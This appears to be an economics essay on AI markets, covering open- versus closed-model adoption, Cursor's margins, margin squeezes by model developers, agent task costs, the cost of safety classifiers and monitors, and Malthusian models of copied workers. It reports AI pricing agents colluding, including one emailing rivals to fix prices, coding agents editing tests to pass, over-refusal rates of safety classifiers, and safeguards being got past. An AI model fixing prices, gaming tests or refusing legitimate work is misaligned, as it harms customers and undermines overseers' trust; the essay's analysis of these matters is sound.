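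Nagle and Yue compared models with similar prices and test scores and found that open-weight models were used 63% to 88% less than closed ones. In the summer of 2025, for example, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science questions and coding. Qwen cost 18 cents per million tokens and GPT-4.1 cost $2, yet GPT-4.1 was used far more. They then simulated every user of a closed model switching to a better and cheaper open-weight one wherever it existed. In the simulation, the average price fell by about 70% and the average test score rose by 14%.

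They extend this to the whole market and estimate that customers could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025. That estimate deserves little weight, because it scales up from a marketplace with about 1% of the business and assumes that buyers care only about price and test scores, which the puzzle gives reason to doubt. Nagle and Yue list ten possible explanations and say they cannot distinguish between them with their data. The evidence makes some of them more plausible than others.

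Poor tests probably explain a good part of it. Benchmarks test models on short, well-defined problems, while a business may care more about whether a model still follows instructions on the fortieth step of a job. The launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 supports this. Demirer and colleagues found that it drew almost all its customers from the previous Sonnet model and barely affected rivals such as GPT-4o. If buyers chose by test score and price alone, a better model should have drawn customers from rivals too. Many evidently wanted a Claude model in particular, for reasons the tests missed.

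The technical effort of switching explains less, at least on OpenRouter, where customers can change models by editing one setting. The rapid turnover of leading models shows that they do. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap closed model, won its large share of programming work within weeks. But an operator that has spent months adjusting its instructions to one model has to test everything again with another. Plenty of customers kept using Claude 3.7 Sonnet after Anthropic released a better version at nearly the same price. This looks like reluctance to repeat that work, though some may have preferred the older model.

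Larger companies rely more on one supplier. On Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, over half of the companies used a single model in a given month. Most of those that used several still sent over 90% of their tokens to one. The sample leans heavily towards OpenAI's models because Azure offered few popular alternatives at the time.

Trust also matters. Many of the best open-weight models come from China, and some buyers worry about security or want an established supplier they can sue if something goes wrong. Nagle and Yue also met companies that mistakenly believed a Chinese model would send their data to China even when it ran on their own machines. But distrust of Chinese companies can't be the whole explanation, because the overlooked bargains in Nagle and Yue's data include GPT OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

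Some buyers don't keep up with new models. Nagle and Yue note that many customers of older closed models could also have saved money by moving to newer closed ones, some of them from the same company. Neither trust in the supplier nor dislike of open-weight models can explain why those customers didn't switch.

The figures also overstate the puzzle, because OpenRouter misses much of the use of open-weight models. Nagle and Yue leave out models that companies run on their own machines and models that companies have trained further for their own purposes, such as Cursor's version of Kimi. An operator with enough engineers to train a model further gets the low price without relying on the original model's quality.

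Unmeasured quality and the work of retesting seem to protect closed developers the most for now, but neither gives much protection against a rival with a clearly better model. The swing in the open-weight share suggests the same thing. Customers moved towards open-weight models while those were improving quickly, then moved away when cheap closed models such as xAI's arrived.

### Cursor's margin

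Most agent operators are private companies that publish no accounts, so evidence on their margins is patchy and much of it second-hand. Cursor has received the most attention. According to 鲍, in *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, Cursor's annualised revenue had reached $2.7 billion by spring 2026, about 14 times the level a year earlier. But its gross margin had been persistently negative, so growth added to its losses.

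Cursor needed cheaper tokens. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, called an urgent all-staff meeting on 5 January 2026 and told them the company had to build its own models. According to 钛媒体's July article *Cursor做到600亿美元，还是没逃出模型厂的手掌心* ("Cursor reached $60 billion and still did not escape the model makers' grip"), these models and other savings restored the company's gross margin.

By then SpaceX had signed a binding contract, in June, to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares (Dina 2026, *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*). When the sale closed on 14 August, Cursor (2026) said that access to SpaceX's chips would let it offer more capable models at lower cost.

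Cursor's price of $60 billion, around 22 times its annual revenue, is compatible with operators earning little, because a buyer pays for what it expects to do with a company. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, said that recent versions of its Grok model had improved noticeably after training on a large amount of Cursor's data. SpaceX could value that data and Cursor's existing customers highly even if a coding agent that rents its models never earns much by itself.

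One operator is a small sample, and coding may be an especially hard business because its customers expect the best models. But the cause of the pressure on Cursor affects every operator that rents a closed model.

### When a supplier is also a rival

In Cursor's early days, its payments made up 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue, according to an employee cited by 鲍. Anthropic then released its own coding agent, Claude Code. Its executives had privately assured Cursor that the product was mainly a research project. By February 2026, Claude Code had annualised revenue of $2.5 billion, about $500 million more than Cursor, and developers were posting on social media that they had cancelled Cursor and switched to Claude Code.

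A made-up example shows what a developer in this position stands to gain. A customer pays an independent operator $100 a month. The operator buys $60 of tokens from the developer, which spends $30 to serve them and earns $30. The developer also sells its own agent for $80 a month. This agent uses the same number of tokens, so the developer earns $50 from each customer who buys it, ignoring other costs.

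The developer's lower price already hurts the operator. If the operator matches that price, it has only $20 left after paying for tokens, while the developer has $50. Each has to cover staff, servers and everything else from what is left. Competition lawyers call this a margin squeeze, and the developer can cause one without changing the terms on which it supplies the operator.

The developer could also make the operator's service worse. It would then earn $50 instead of $30 from each customer who switches to its own agent, but lose the $30 from each customer who switches to an agent that runs on another company's model. Making the service worse therefore raises the developer's profit if more than 60% of the customers who leave switch to its agent.

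*The Inference Bottleneck* describes several ways a developer can disadvantage rivals that rely on its model, all without changing a published price. It can put their requests further back in the queue, set tighter limits on their use or hold back new features for a few months. If its agent chooses among tools and services, the agent can favour the developer's own. Outsiders would struggle to detect any of this, and the developer can usually offer an innocent reason, such as a shortage of machines or a concern about misuse. The essay also cites work suggesting that a dominant company may do best by keeping rivals "living but not thriving", because their products make its own model more useful.

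The essay proposes a test that repeatedly sends the same kinds of request through the developer's own application and through a rival's, from the same region and at the same level of service. A gap of over 15% in the slowest responses or in rejected requests would call for an explanation if it lasted a week without a documented reason. A developer's own agent can be faster for legitimate reasons, such as running in the same building as the model. The essay shows that the practice is possible and potentially profitable, but it reports no measurements, so it doesn't show how often the practice happens.

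It is easier to see when a developer cuts off an operator's supply. 鲍 reports that Anthropic had earlier cut off Windsurf, another coding company, while Windsurf was in takeover talks, and that this alarmed Cursor's management. OpenAI later stopped supplying Cursor after the SpaceX purchase. Both cases show how exposed operators are to losing supply, but each involved an actual or possible change of ownership, so neither shows a developer dropping an operator simply because it competes.

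A powerful supplier can take most of the profit from operators even when it doesn't compete with them. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model a single AI supplier that charges businesses in two ways. A usage fee rises with the amount of AI a business uses, and an access fee is a fixed sum for using it at all. New businesses keep entering until profit disappears, which gives this condition for each one:

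(p − m) × q = F + φ

Here p is the price the business charges, m is its marginal cost including the usage fee, q is the quantity it sells, F is its other fixed cost and φ is the access fee. The left side is what the business earns above marginal cost, all of which goes to cover its fixed costs.

In the model, the percentage mark-up depends only on how easily customers swap one business's product for another's, which σ measures. Each business needs revenue of σ × (F + φ) to survive. If σ is 5 and F and φ are both $500,000, each business needs $5 million in revenue, and a $100 million market has room for 20. If the supplier raises the access fee to $1.5 million, each needs $10 million and only ten survive. The survivors are twice as large but still earn only an ordinary return. If the supplier raises the usage fee instead, businesses pass the increase on to their customers through higher prices.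 A regulator that caps only one of the fees leaves the supplier free to raise the other.

Real operators can choose among several developers and many open-weight models, so nobody can charge them as much as this imaginary monopolist would. That choice rescued Cursor's gross margin. Cursor could train Kimi further, and by its own account it had done over 85% of the work in the model version it released in May 2026. Few operators can afford to do the same. For the rest, an open-weight model is useful mainly as a threat in negotiations, and a developer will take that threat seriously only if the model could do the job.

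### Software that sets prices

Prices can also stay high because rivals stop undercutting one another. Sellers who agree to do this form a cartel, which is illegal in most countries. Sometimes they do it without an agreement, because each expects a price cut would only start a price war. Economists call this tacit collusion, and it is much harder to prosecute. It could become more common if businesses let AI agents set their prices, since software can monitor rivals' prices constantly and respond at once.

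Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer tested this in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). They first asked models to set prices for a seller with no competitors, and GPT-4 reliably found a price close to the most profitable one. They then had two GPT-4 agents compete for 300 rounds in a simulated market. In each round, an agent saw both sellers' past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself, then chose a price and updated its notes. The agents could not message each other, and nothing in their instructions suggested that they should cooperate.

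Economists can calculate a competitive price, which two such sellers would charge if each made the best response to the other's current price, and a monopoly price, which they would charge if they acted as one. The agents settled well above the competitive price, and under one set of instructions they came close to the monopoly price. Both sets told the agents to maximise long-run profit, but the other set also reminded them that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales. Agents given this reminder charged noticeably less, although still more than the competitive price. A wish to avoid a price war may explain the higher prices, since agents that kept prices high mentioned it more often in their notes.

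Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run small businesses, reported a more blatant case in February 2026. In its Vending-Bench Arena, several agents each run a simulated vending machine at the same location for a year. They order stock, set prices and can email one another, and the one with the most money at the end wins. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had been told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, wrote to its competitors to propose common prices, then congratulated itself when they went along. This was an ordinary cartel with a written record, so existing law could deal with it if real businesses' agents did the same.

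The markets for hosting and for agents have many more sellers than either experiment did. A seller that undercuts a single rival briefly takes the whole market, which is worth two rounds of its usual half share. With 20 sellers, the same move is worth 20 rounds of its usual share, so the temptation is ten times as great. Fast software partly offsets this, because if the other sellers respond within an hour, 20 rounds pass in less than a day and a seller gains very little by cutting its price first.

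The 2025 data show no sign of such an understanding among hosts. Weighted by use, the prices of open-weight models changed in 10.5% of weeks and tended to fall, while those of closed models changed in only 0.9%. Tacit collusion would be more plausible among developers of closed models, because there are few of them and they rarely changed their prices. But developers also tend to keep prices steady when they expect to replace a model soon, and the price cuts of summer 2026 would have broken any understanding between them.

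Both experiments also fix the number of sellers in advance, so they don't account for new competitors. If high prices attract newcomers, as in Athey and Scott Morton's model, the market ends up with more businesses that each sell less. Customers still pay the high price, but the money goes to cover more offices and sales teams. Pricing agents could therefore raise operators' mark-ups for years without raising their operating margins much.

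### Which layers are thin

How long a newcomer needs to enter each market explains most of the difference in margins. Designing a competitive chip and getting it manufactured takes years, and Nvidia earns its margin in the meantime. A new developer with enough money can reach the frontier in months, so the leading developers have to keep spending what they earn on the next model. Their operating margins range from modest to deeply negative even though their mark-ups are often large. A host can start as soon as it has machines, and probably has the thinnest margin per token in the chain.

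Agent operators also face easy entry, and their main supplier may be their strongest competitor, a problem most hosts don't have. An operator that rents a closed model and adds a good interface should expect a thin margin, and Cursor's was negative. Operators can do better if they have data or customers that rivals can't easily win, or if the task is simple enough for a cheap model.

The largest agent businesses are also becoming part of bigger companies. Anthropic's results include Claude Code's, SpaceX owns Cursor, and Salesforce owns Fin. A parent company can run an agent at a loss for years if the agent helps sell the parent's chips, models or other software. A smaller operator has to match the subsidized price out of its own revenue.

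## What an agent's task costs and how much of that is safety

An operator that charges by the completed task has to recover the cost of its failures too. Each attempt uses tokens. It may also use paid tools, such as a search service or a rented machine for running code, and some of a reviewer's time. Completed tasks bring further costs, because customers ask for support and some mistakes end in refunds or lawsuits. If the operator earns nothing from a failed attempt, one completed task costs it:

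(M + T + H) ÷ s + S + L

M is the cost of the model's tokens, T the cost of tools and H the cost of human review, each averaged over all attempts. The success rate s is the share of attempts that end in a completed task. S is the cost of support and L is the expected cost of refunds and legal claims, both per completed task. In *AI to ROI Metrics*, a newsletter for executives, Rike and Buchanan (2026) also count review time and call the cost of a successful result "cost per outcome".

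Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* that users of coding agents usually pay for the tokens even if the task fails. An operator paid this way can leave out the division by s.

Averaging over all attempts matters because failures tend to cost more than successes. Suppose eight attempts in ten succeed, a success costs $1.60 and a failure costs $2.40. Dividing $1.60 by 80% gives $2.00 per completed task. But the ten attempts cost $17.60 in total, so each of the eight completed tasks actually costs $2.20. An operator that relied on the $2.00 figure and charged $2.10 would lose $0.10 per completed task while believing it was making a profit.

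The token cost M has its own formula, in which each p is a price per million tokens:

M = (input × p<sub>in</sub> + cache writes × 1.25 × p<sub>in</sub> + cache reads × p<sub>cache</sub> + output × p<sub>out</sub>) ÷ 1,000,000

Anthropic, like OpenAI, charges 25% more for cache writes than for ordinary input. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) compared this formula with the actual bills for 2,848 runs of Claude Code. The formula was off by about 1% for the typical run but by much more for a few, which left 8.7% of the total bill unexplained.

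### Measured costs in 2026

Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues tracked one engineer's use of Claude Code for ten weeks in the summer of 2026 (*Re-Reading Is Not Free*, 2026). The engineer gave the agent 752 tasks, which used 993 million tokens, or about 1.3 million each. Cache reads made up 94.8% of the tokens and output only 0.4%.

At Claude Opus 5.5's launch prices, the average task would have cost about 67 cents: 32 cents for cache writes, 25 cents for cache reads and 10 cents for output. Cache reads would account for 37% of the cost, which suggests that Woolf's much higher figure is a share of tokens, not of dollars. The actual cost would be higher, because the agent delegated some work to copies of itself and these totals leave out what the copies used.

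The same request could also cost several times as much late in a long session as at the start, because the stored text that the agent reread at each step grew from 70,000 tokens to 372,000 over the session. Within a single task, it grew only 1.4-fold. Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that starting every task in a fresh session would cut energy use by about 60%, though nobody has checked their energy model against measurements for texts this long.

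Removing text can also raise costs. Weinberger and Hozez tested software that shortens what an agent's tools send back to the model. The most aggressive version removed 38.4% of that text but raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra steps to find what was missing.

Costs vary even when an agent repeats the same task. Bai and colleagues ran eight models on 500 software problems, four times each. The most expensive run of a problem typically used twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. The models also used more tokens on problems they all failed than on problems they all solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi K2. A likely reason is that agents are bad at noticing when a task is beyond them, so they keep rereading and re-editing the same files.

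An operator that quotes a fixed price per task takes on this risk. It can't easily get a reliable estimate from the model first, because the models' forecasts of their own token use were usually too low and correlated only weakly with actual use (0.39 at best).

For newer models, the best figures come from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In November 2026, its *Coding Agent Benchmarks* listed 28 combinations of model, effort setting and agent software, with costs from $0.18 to $44.22 per task. The table shows some of them. The last column divides cost by score to estimate the cost of a success, but only roughly, because one of the three tests behind the score gives partial credit.

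| Model and effort setting | Agent software | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Score (%) | Cost ÷ score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | Claude Code | 24.0 million | $44.22 | 56 | $78.96 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | Claude Code | 5.1 million | $7.51 | 58 | $12.95 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, medium | Claude Code | 1.9 million | $2.89 | 53 | $5.45 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, maximum | Claude Code | 12.4 million | $2.25 | 30 | $7.50 |
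| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | Codex | 4.7 million | $5.12 | 53 | $9.66 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, medium | Codex | 1.0 million | $1.20 | 49 | $2.45 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, medium | Codex | 2.3 million | $0.57 | 45 | $1.27 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, maximum | Claude Code | 14.8 million | $0.58 | 39 | $1.49 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, maximum | Codex | 18.0 million | $0.59 | 28 | $2.11 |
| GPT-6 Luna, maximum | Codex | 10.1 million | $0.19 | 26 | $0.73 |

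Raising Fable's effort from high to maximum multiplied the cost by almost six and lowered the score by two points. Haiku, Anthropic's small, cheap model, used so many tokens and failed so often that its cost per success was higher than Fable's at medium effort. The tasks are hard, so an operator doing routine repairs would have lower costs and more successes.

The agent software also affects the cost, as the two GLM rows show. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites research in which the cost of a finished feature varied about 2.5-fold between agent programs running the same model.

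Tokens may also account for less than half the variable cost of running agents. Nexithon Technologies' *AI Agents Broke the Token Bill* (2026) quotes an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that puts their share at 20% to 25%. The figure is second-hand, but if it's about right, the other variable costs add up to three to four times the cost of tokens.

### A worked example

In this illustrative example, an agent's task uses 3 million cache-read tokens, 100,000 input tokens and 30,000 output tokens, and the customer pays $2.00. The example assumes that every attempt succeeds. The operator spends 5% of its computing bill on automatic safety checks and an average of 10 cents per task on human review. The table compares the launch prices of Opus 5.5 with those of DeepSeek V4 Flash, the cheap open-weight model from April 2026.

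| Per task | Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Cache reads | $0.60 | $0.008 |
| Input | $0.40 | $0.014 |
| Output | $0.60 | $0.008 |
| Computing in total | $1.60 | $0.031 |
| Automatic safety checks | $0.08 | $0.002 |
| Human review | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Left from $2.00 | $0.22 | $1.87 |

With Opus 5.5, safety costs 18 cents, which is 9% of revenue and 45% of the 40 cents the operator would otherwise have kept. The remaining 22 cents still has to cover tools, support, liability, staff and research. The example also leaves out the surcharge on cache writes, which could add up to 10 cents to the cost.

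With V4 Flash, human review alone costs more than three times as much as the computing. The operator can easily afford this at a price of $2.00, but its rivals can use V4 Flash too, so the price is unlikely to stay there. If it fell to 15 cents, the operator would have about 12 cents left after computing, and safety would take 10 of them. Cheaper models therefore don't make safety affordable if prices fall along with computing costs, because a reviewer's wages stay the same. (V4 Flash would also fail more often than Opus on hard work and might need more review.)

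A reviewer who earns $30 an hour and spends two minutes on each task costs $1.00 per task, so with ten cents per task the operator can have only one task in ten checked. Checking every task would cost more than twice the 40-cent margin.

Whether these costs come out of the operator's profit depends on whether its rivals bear them too. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) gives an example of two suppliers whose models are equally good for a task, but one has a cost of 1 cent per token and the other 4 cents. The cheaper supplier wins the work at about 4 cents per token, the price at which the other drops out, and makes a profit of 3 cents. Suppose safety then adds 1 cent per token. If both suppliers bear that cost, the price rises to 5 cents and the winner still makes 3. If only the winner bears it, the price stays at 4 cents and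 its profit falls to 2.

The paper proposes a marketplace where the buyer sets a minimum quality and suppliers below that level don't get the work. If the buyer's definition of quality included safety, every bidder would have to pay for it.

### What automatic checks cost

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on what safety measures cost. Its Constitutional Classifiers are smaller AI models that screen a larger model's requests and answers and block any that would help someone make chemical, biological or similar weapons. The "constitution" is a written list of what is allowed and forbidden, which Anthropic uses to generate training examples.

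*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which used two classifiers. One checked each request, and the other checked the answer token by token. Together they raised computing costs by 23.7% and the share of ordinary requests that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They first built a classifier that reads the question and answer together, which worked better but cost 50% more than the old pair. To reduce the cost, they had a small classifier screen every conversation and pass only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. They also based the screening on a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model already computes as it writes. For a mid-sized open model, they calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per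 token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

In a month of real traffic, the probe forwarded about 5.5% of conversations. The whole system used 3.5% as much computing as the paper's version of the old pair of classifiers and resisted attacks better than any other design tested. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing at roughly 1% for a model the size of Claude Opus 4.

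In the worked example, an overhead of 23.7% would cost 38 cents, nearly all of the operator's 40-cent margin. An overhead of 1% would cost less than 2 cents. Better engineering achieved that reduction within a year. The overhead figures are a company's measurements of its own product, but other research is consistent with them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper about Google's model, cites work in which a probe backed up by a language model achieved most of the performance of the language model alone, for little more than the cost of the probe.

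The successor's 0.05% refusal rate is harder to interpret because there are two baselines for it. Anthropic calls it an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old pair for their own comparison, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, which would make the drop about a third.

Operators that rent a closed model don't see this cost separately, because the developer runs the classifiers and includes the expense in the token price. An operator that hosts an open-weight model has to add its own checks or go without, and those checks can be expensive relative to a cheap model. The 5% in the worked example comes to a fifth of a cent on V4 Flash, which would be a realistic cost for a probe. The separate checker used on Opus would still cost 8 cents, more than twice the cost of the V4 Flash computing it checked.

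These classifiers look for dangerous subjects. An operator may also want to monitor what its agent does, for example to catch it deleting a customer's files. Token prices give a rough idea of the cost. In the worked example, the agent reads or writes 130,000 new tokens. GPT-6 Luna, at 10 cents per million input tokens, could read them all once for 1.3 cents, under 1% of the Opus bill. If Luna checked every step as it happened, it would also have to reread the earlier steps, which would add about 3 cents at its cache price. Using Opus 5.5 as the monitor would cost 52 cents for a single reading, a third of the agent's own bill. An operator therefore has a strong reason to use a weak monitor, which may miss what a strong agent does.

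Written safety rules also add to the cost of each run, because the agent sends its standing instructions to the model again at every step. Weinberger and Hozez attribute about three quarters of the cost of their runs to these instructions and the tool descriptions. In a 50-step task on Opus 5.5, an extra 2,000 tokens of safety rules would cost about 1 cent to store and 2 cents to reread.

### The alignment tax

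People who work on AI safety use the term "alignment tax" for the capability, money or time that a developer or user gives up to have a safe system instead of an unsafe one. The cleanest way to measure it is to compare the same model with and without a safety measure.

In 2022, OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, using people's ratings of its answers. The trained model did worse on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training text back in. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing that GPT-3 had required. Anthropic reported the same year that similar training hurt its small models but improved some of the scores of its larger ones.

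These results are encouraging but old, and both companies were mainly training their models to be more helpful. OpenAI's raters preferred a small model with this training to a model without it that had over a hundred times as many parameters. A developer that cared nothing about safety would still pay for such training. The 2022 results are much less informative about the cost of training a model to turn down work that a customer would pay for.

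That cost is easier to see in refusals. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with unusually strict classifiers for biology and computer security. Flagged requests went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, or were refused. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* collects outside testers' results. One tester, Vals AI, which tests models on business tasks, scored Fable once with Opus 4.8 answering flagged requests and once with refusals counted as failures. The second method lowered Fable's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93.2% to 55.6%, and its rank from second to 94th. But it lowered Fable's overall score by only 0.2 points, because most of the tasks had nothing to do with biology or security.

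A test called Agents' Last Exam gives a similar result for long tasks. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone and 17.6% of those where the safeguards brought in Opus 4.8. The second group was apparently no harder, because GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of the tasks that Fable handled alone and 24.0% of all tasks. The safeguards therefore probably lowered Fable's pass rate by about five percentage points on the tasks they interrupted.

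Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* uses a simpler measure for coding agents, scoring any attempt that ends in a safety refusal as zero. Refusals on 2% of attempts can therefore lower an agent's score by at most 2 points. The actual loss is smaller, since the agent would have failed some of those attempts anyway.

Some refusals prevent harm, so not every refusal is a needless expense. *BioFirewall* (2026) separates the two kinds by reporting how often three Claude models refused to assess genetic sequences from toxins and how often they refused to assess harmless ones.

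| Model | Refused toxin sequences | Refused harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Opus refused nearly as many toxin requests as Sonnet, with about a sixth of the wrongful refusals. Much of what Sonnet's users lost therefore came from its poor ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, a problem better training can reduce, and only a small part came from caution. Haiku's users lost nothing to refusals but got no protection.

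How much an operator loses to wrongful refusals depends on its line of work. If the agent in the worked example refused 0.05% of tasks at the outset, the operator would lose 0.05% of its 40-cent margin, or 0.02 cents per task. At the same margin, a biology company whose agent refused 38% of legitimate tasks would lose about 15 cents per task, and the customer would probably leave.

Even a low refusal rate may disrupt agents more than chatbots, because agents send many requests per task. If each of 50 steps had an independent 0.05% chance of a refusal, 2.5% of tasks would hit at least one. The real figure should be lower, because refusals cluster in a few sensitive tasks and the steps in an ordinary task are unlikely to trigger a classifier.

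Safety work can also delay a release. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company could have held Fable back until it had a more precise biology classifier, which would have taken "weeks or months". Instead, it released the model with almost all biology questions blocked. In August, about two months after the launch, an improved classifier cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. The decision to release early mostly disadvantaged biologists, while everyone else got the model sooner.

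Delaying the release would have been expensive. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 works out to about $1.3 billion a week. If a new model raised that by a hypothetical 5%, each week of delay would cost $65 million in sales, enough to fund a lot of classifier research. A developer that plans far enough ahead can do the safety work while the model is still in training, so the delay may be short or zero.

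### Fixed and per-task costs

The costs of human review, wrongful refusals and computing for classifiers grow with the number of tasks. Writing the rules, building the checks and testing the agent before release cost about the same whether the agent does a thousand tasks or a billion. Anthropic incurred such a fixed cost in the month before Fable's launch, when it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its safeguards (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

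If v is the safety cost that recurs with every task, F is the fixed cost per year and N is the number of tasks per year, then:

safety cost per task = v + F ÷ N

Suppose F is $6 million a year, enough for a small team and its computing. An operator that completes a million tasks a month would pay 50 cents per task, more than twice the 22 cents it has left in the worked example. An operator ten times as large would pay 5 cents. With 22 cents left per task, an operator needs about 27 million tasks a year to cover F.

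Large firms therefore have an advantage. Legal duties to test, document and report add to the fixed cost F, so they increase that advantage unless the law exempts small firms. A small operator can reduce this disadvantage by renting a closed model, because the developer spreads the cost of its classifiers over all its customers. Comparisons of price and test scores leave out this benefit of closed models. But the classifiers cover only the dangers the developer has chosen to cover, and the developer doesn't test whether a particular retailer's agent gives correct refunds.

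Size doesn't help with v as much. An operator with ten times as many tasks needs about ten times as many reviewers, though it may be better at choosing which tasks to check.

Competition also affects the two safety costs differently. If price falls to marginal cost, it still covers a safety cost that every rival bears on each task, but not F or the cost of training a model. Fixed safety spending is therefore probably more vulnerable when margins are thin.

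### Safety that pays for itself

Some safety measures cost nothing overall because they prevent failures that the operator would have paid for. Suppose an attempt costs C, a check adds c, and the check raises the success rate from s to s′. The check lowers the cost of a completed task if:

s′ ÷ s > 1 + c ÷ C

In the worked example, c is 18 cents and C is $1.60, so the success rate has to rise by more than 11.25%. A starting rate of 80% would have to reach 89%. The automatic checks alone cost 5% as much as computing and would have to raise the success rate from 80% to 84%. This condition includes only wasted attempts, so a check that also prevents refunds can pay for itself with a smaller improvement.

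A limit on steps or spending is the easiest safety measure to justify on cost. Bai and colleagues found that an agent's success rate on a given problem stopped improving after moderate spending, and that the most expensive runs contained many repeated edits. Stopping an agent that is repeating itself saves tokens and keeps it from doing more damage. The limit can save money overall, provided it doesn't cut off too many tasks that would have succeeded.

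Checks on cheating can also be profitable. A coding agent sometimes passes a test by editing the test instead of fixing the program. Artificial Analysis has a second AI model read the full record of each passing attempt on one of its benchmarks, and scores the attempt zero if the agent cheated. An operator whose customers check that closely loses the sale when its agent cheats, so it has a commercial reason to catch the cheating first.

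Human review pays when errors are expensive. If one task in a thousand leads to a $500 claim, the expected liability is 50 cents per task. Spending ten cents per task on review that prevented half of these errors would save 25 cents. If the typical claim were $50, the same review would save 2.5 cents, less than it costs.

Classifiers against weapons research seldom pay for themselves in this way. They don't improve the work customers get, and most of the possible victims have no contract with the operator. A government can make the operator bear some of that risk. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government placed export controls on the model because of a report that researchers had got past its safeguards. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it withdrew the model from everyone until 1 July. It argued that much weaker models could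 do what the report described, so better safeguards might not have prevented the order. To get the controls lifted, it added another classifier, which increased interruptions to harmless coding work.

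## Whether free copying drives earnings down to the cost of computing

If the comparison with Malthus holds, operators will keep adding copies of an agent until each one earns only enough to pay for its computing. Since the 1990s, economists have worked out versions of this argument for machines that can do human jobs. Most of their models support the conclusion about earnings but don't imply that everyone involved ends up poor.

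### Malthus's model

Two equations are enough to state Malthus's mechanism:

y = 10 − N ÷ 1,000

growth rate of N = k × (y − s)

In a hypothetical valley with a fixed amount of land, N farmers each harvest y bags of grain a year and need s = 2 bags to survive. Each extra farmer lowers the harvest per head. The population grows when y exceeds s, and k measures how quickly it responds to the surplus. With 4,000 farmers, each harvests 6 bags, so the population grows until it reaches 8,000 and each harvests 2. If a new method then doubles every harvest, those 8,000 farmers have 4 bags each at first, but the population grows to 9,000 and the harvest per head falls back to 2.

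Farmers can stay above subsistence if methods keep improving faster than people multiply. If progress lets the valley support g per cent more people every year at the same income, income settles at the level where population growth just keeps up:

y − s = g ÷ k

With progress of 1% a year and a population that grows 0.5% a year for each spare bag, every farmer permanently keeps 2 bags more than the minimum.

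In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications* (2017), Korinek and Stiglitz judge that Malthus's account fitted most of human history until roughly when he published it. Rich countries then escaped because production grew faster than the population (g rose in the equation) and people chose to have fewer children (k fell).

For software, k, the rate at which operators add agents for each dollar of surplus, is very large. If operators add 10% to the number of agents every day for each dollar that an agent-hour earns above its cost, and demand doubles every year (about 0.2% a day), the surplus settles at around two cents an hour. Economic growth can't keep pace with copying that takes minutes, so on this point the argument is stronger for agents than it ever was for people. Restraint doesn't help much either, because if one operator declines to copy its agents, others will take the work.

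### Hanson's copied workers

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) considered what would happen if workers could be copied. He imagined "uploads", computer simulations of particular human brains that could do whatever the original person could do. One upload is a contract lawyer. When someone offers to pay for a copy of her, she agrees if she expects the copy to earn enough for a life worth living. The copy can even start in debt for its own hardware, as long as its wages will cover the repayments.

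An uploaded contract lawyer who is willing to be copied will keep agreeing to it until wages fall to the lowest income she would accept for a copy. Even if most uploads refuse such terms, a few willing lawyers can supply the whole market, provided there are too many of them to agree to keep wages up. Wages for contract law then fall close to the minimum that the most willing lawyer accepts, and her copies make up a large share of all contract lawyers.

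In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson turned this into a growth model. Investors can buy ordinary computers or machines that replace workers, and they keep buying whichever pays better until the two pay the same. This ties the wage to the price of hardware:

wage = (i + d) × P

A machine that can do the job has to earn enough each year to cover the interest on its price and its loss in value as such machines get cheaper. If the machine costs $10,000, interest is 5% and prices halve every two years (a continuous rate of about 35% a year), it has to earn about $4,000 a year. Two years later, a new machine costs $5,000 and the wage for the job is about $2,000 a year.

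With parameters that Hanson calls conservative, total output grows 45% a year instead of 4.3%. The number of workers more than doubles every year, so output per worker still falls. Hanson notes that people could become much richer anyway if they kept a constant share of the capital. Human wages could also keep rising if customers kept spending a steady share of their income on service from real people.

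Hanson's later book *The Age of Em* calls these workers "ems", short for emulations, and pictures an employer training one for a job and then copying it a million times. In an interview with Gizmodo, Hanson gave a fuller formula for what an em would earn:

wage = hardware cost + training cost ÷ number of copies + the extra payoff needed to get two ems to compete

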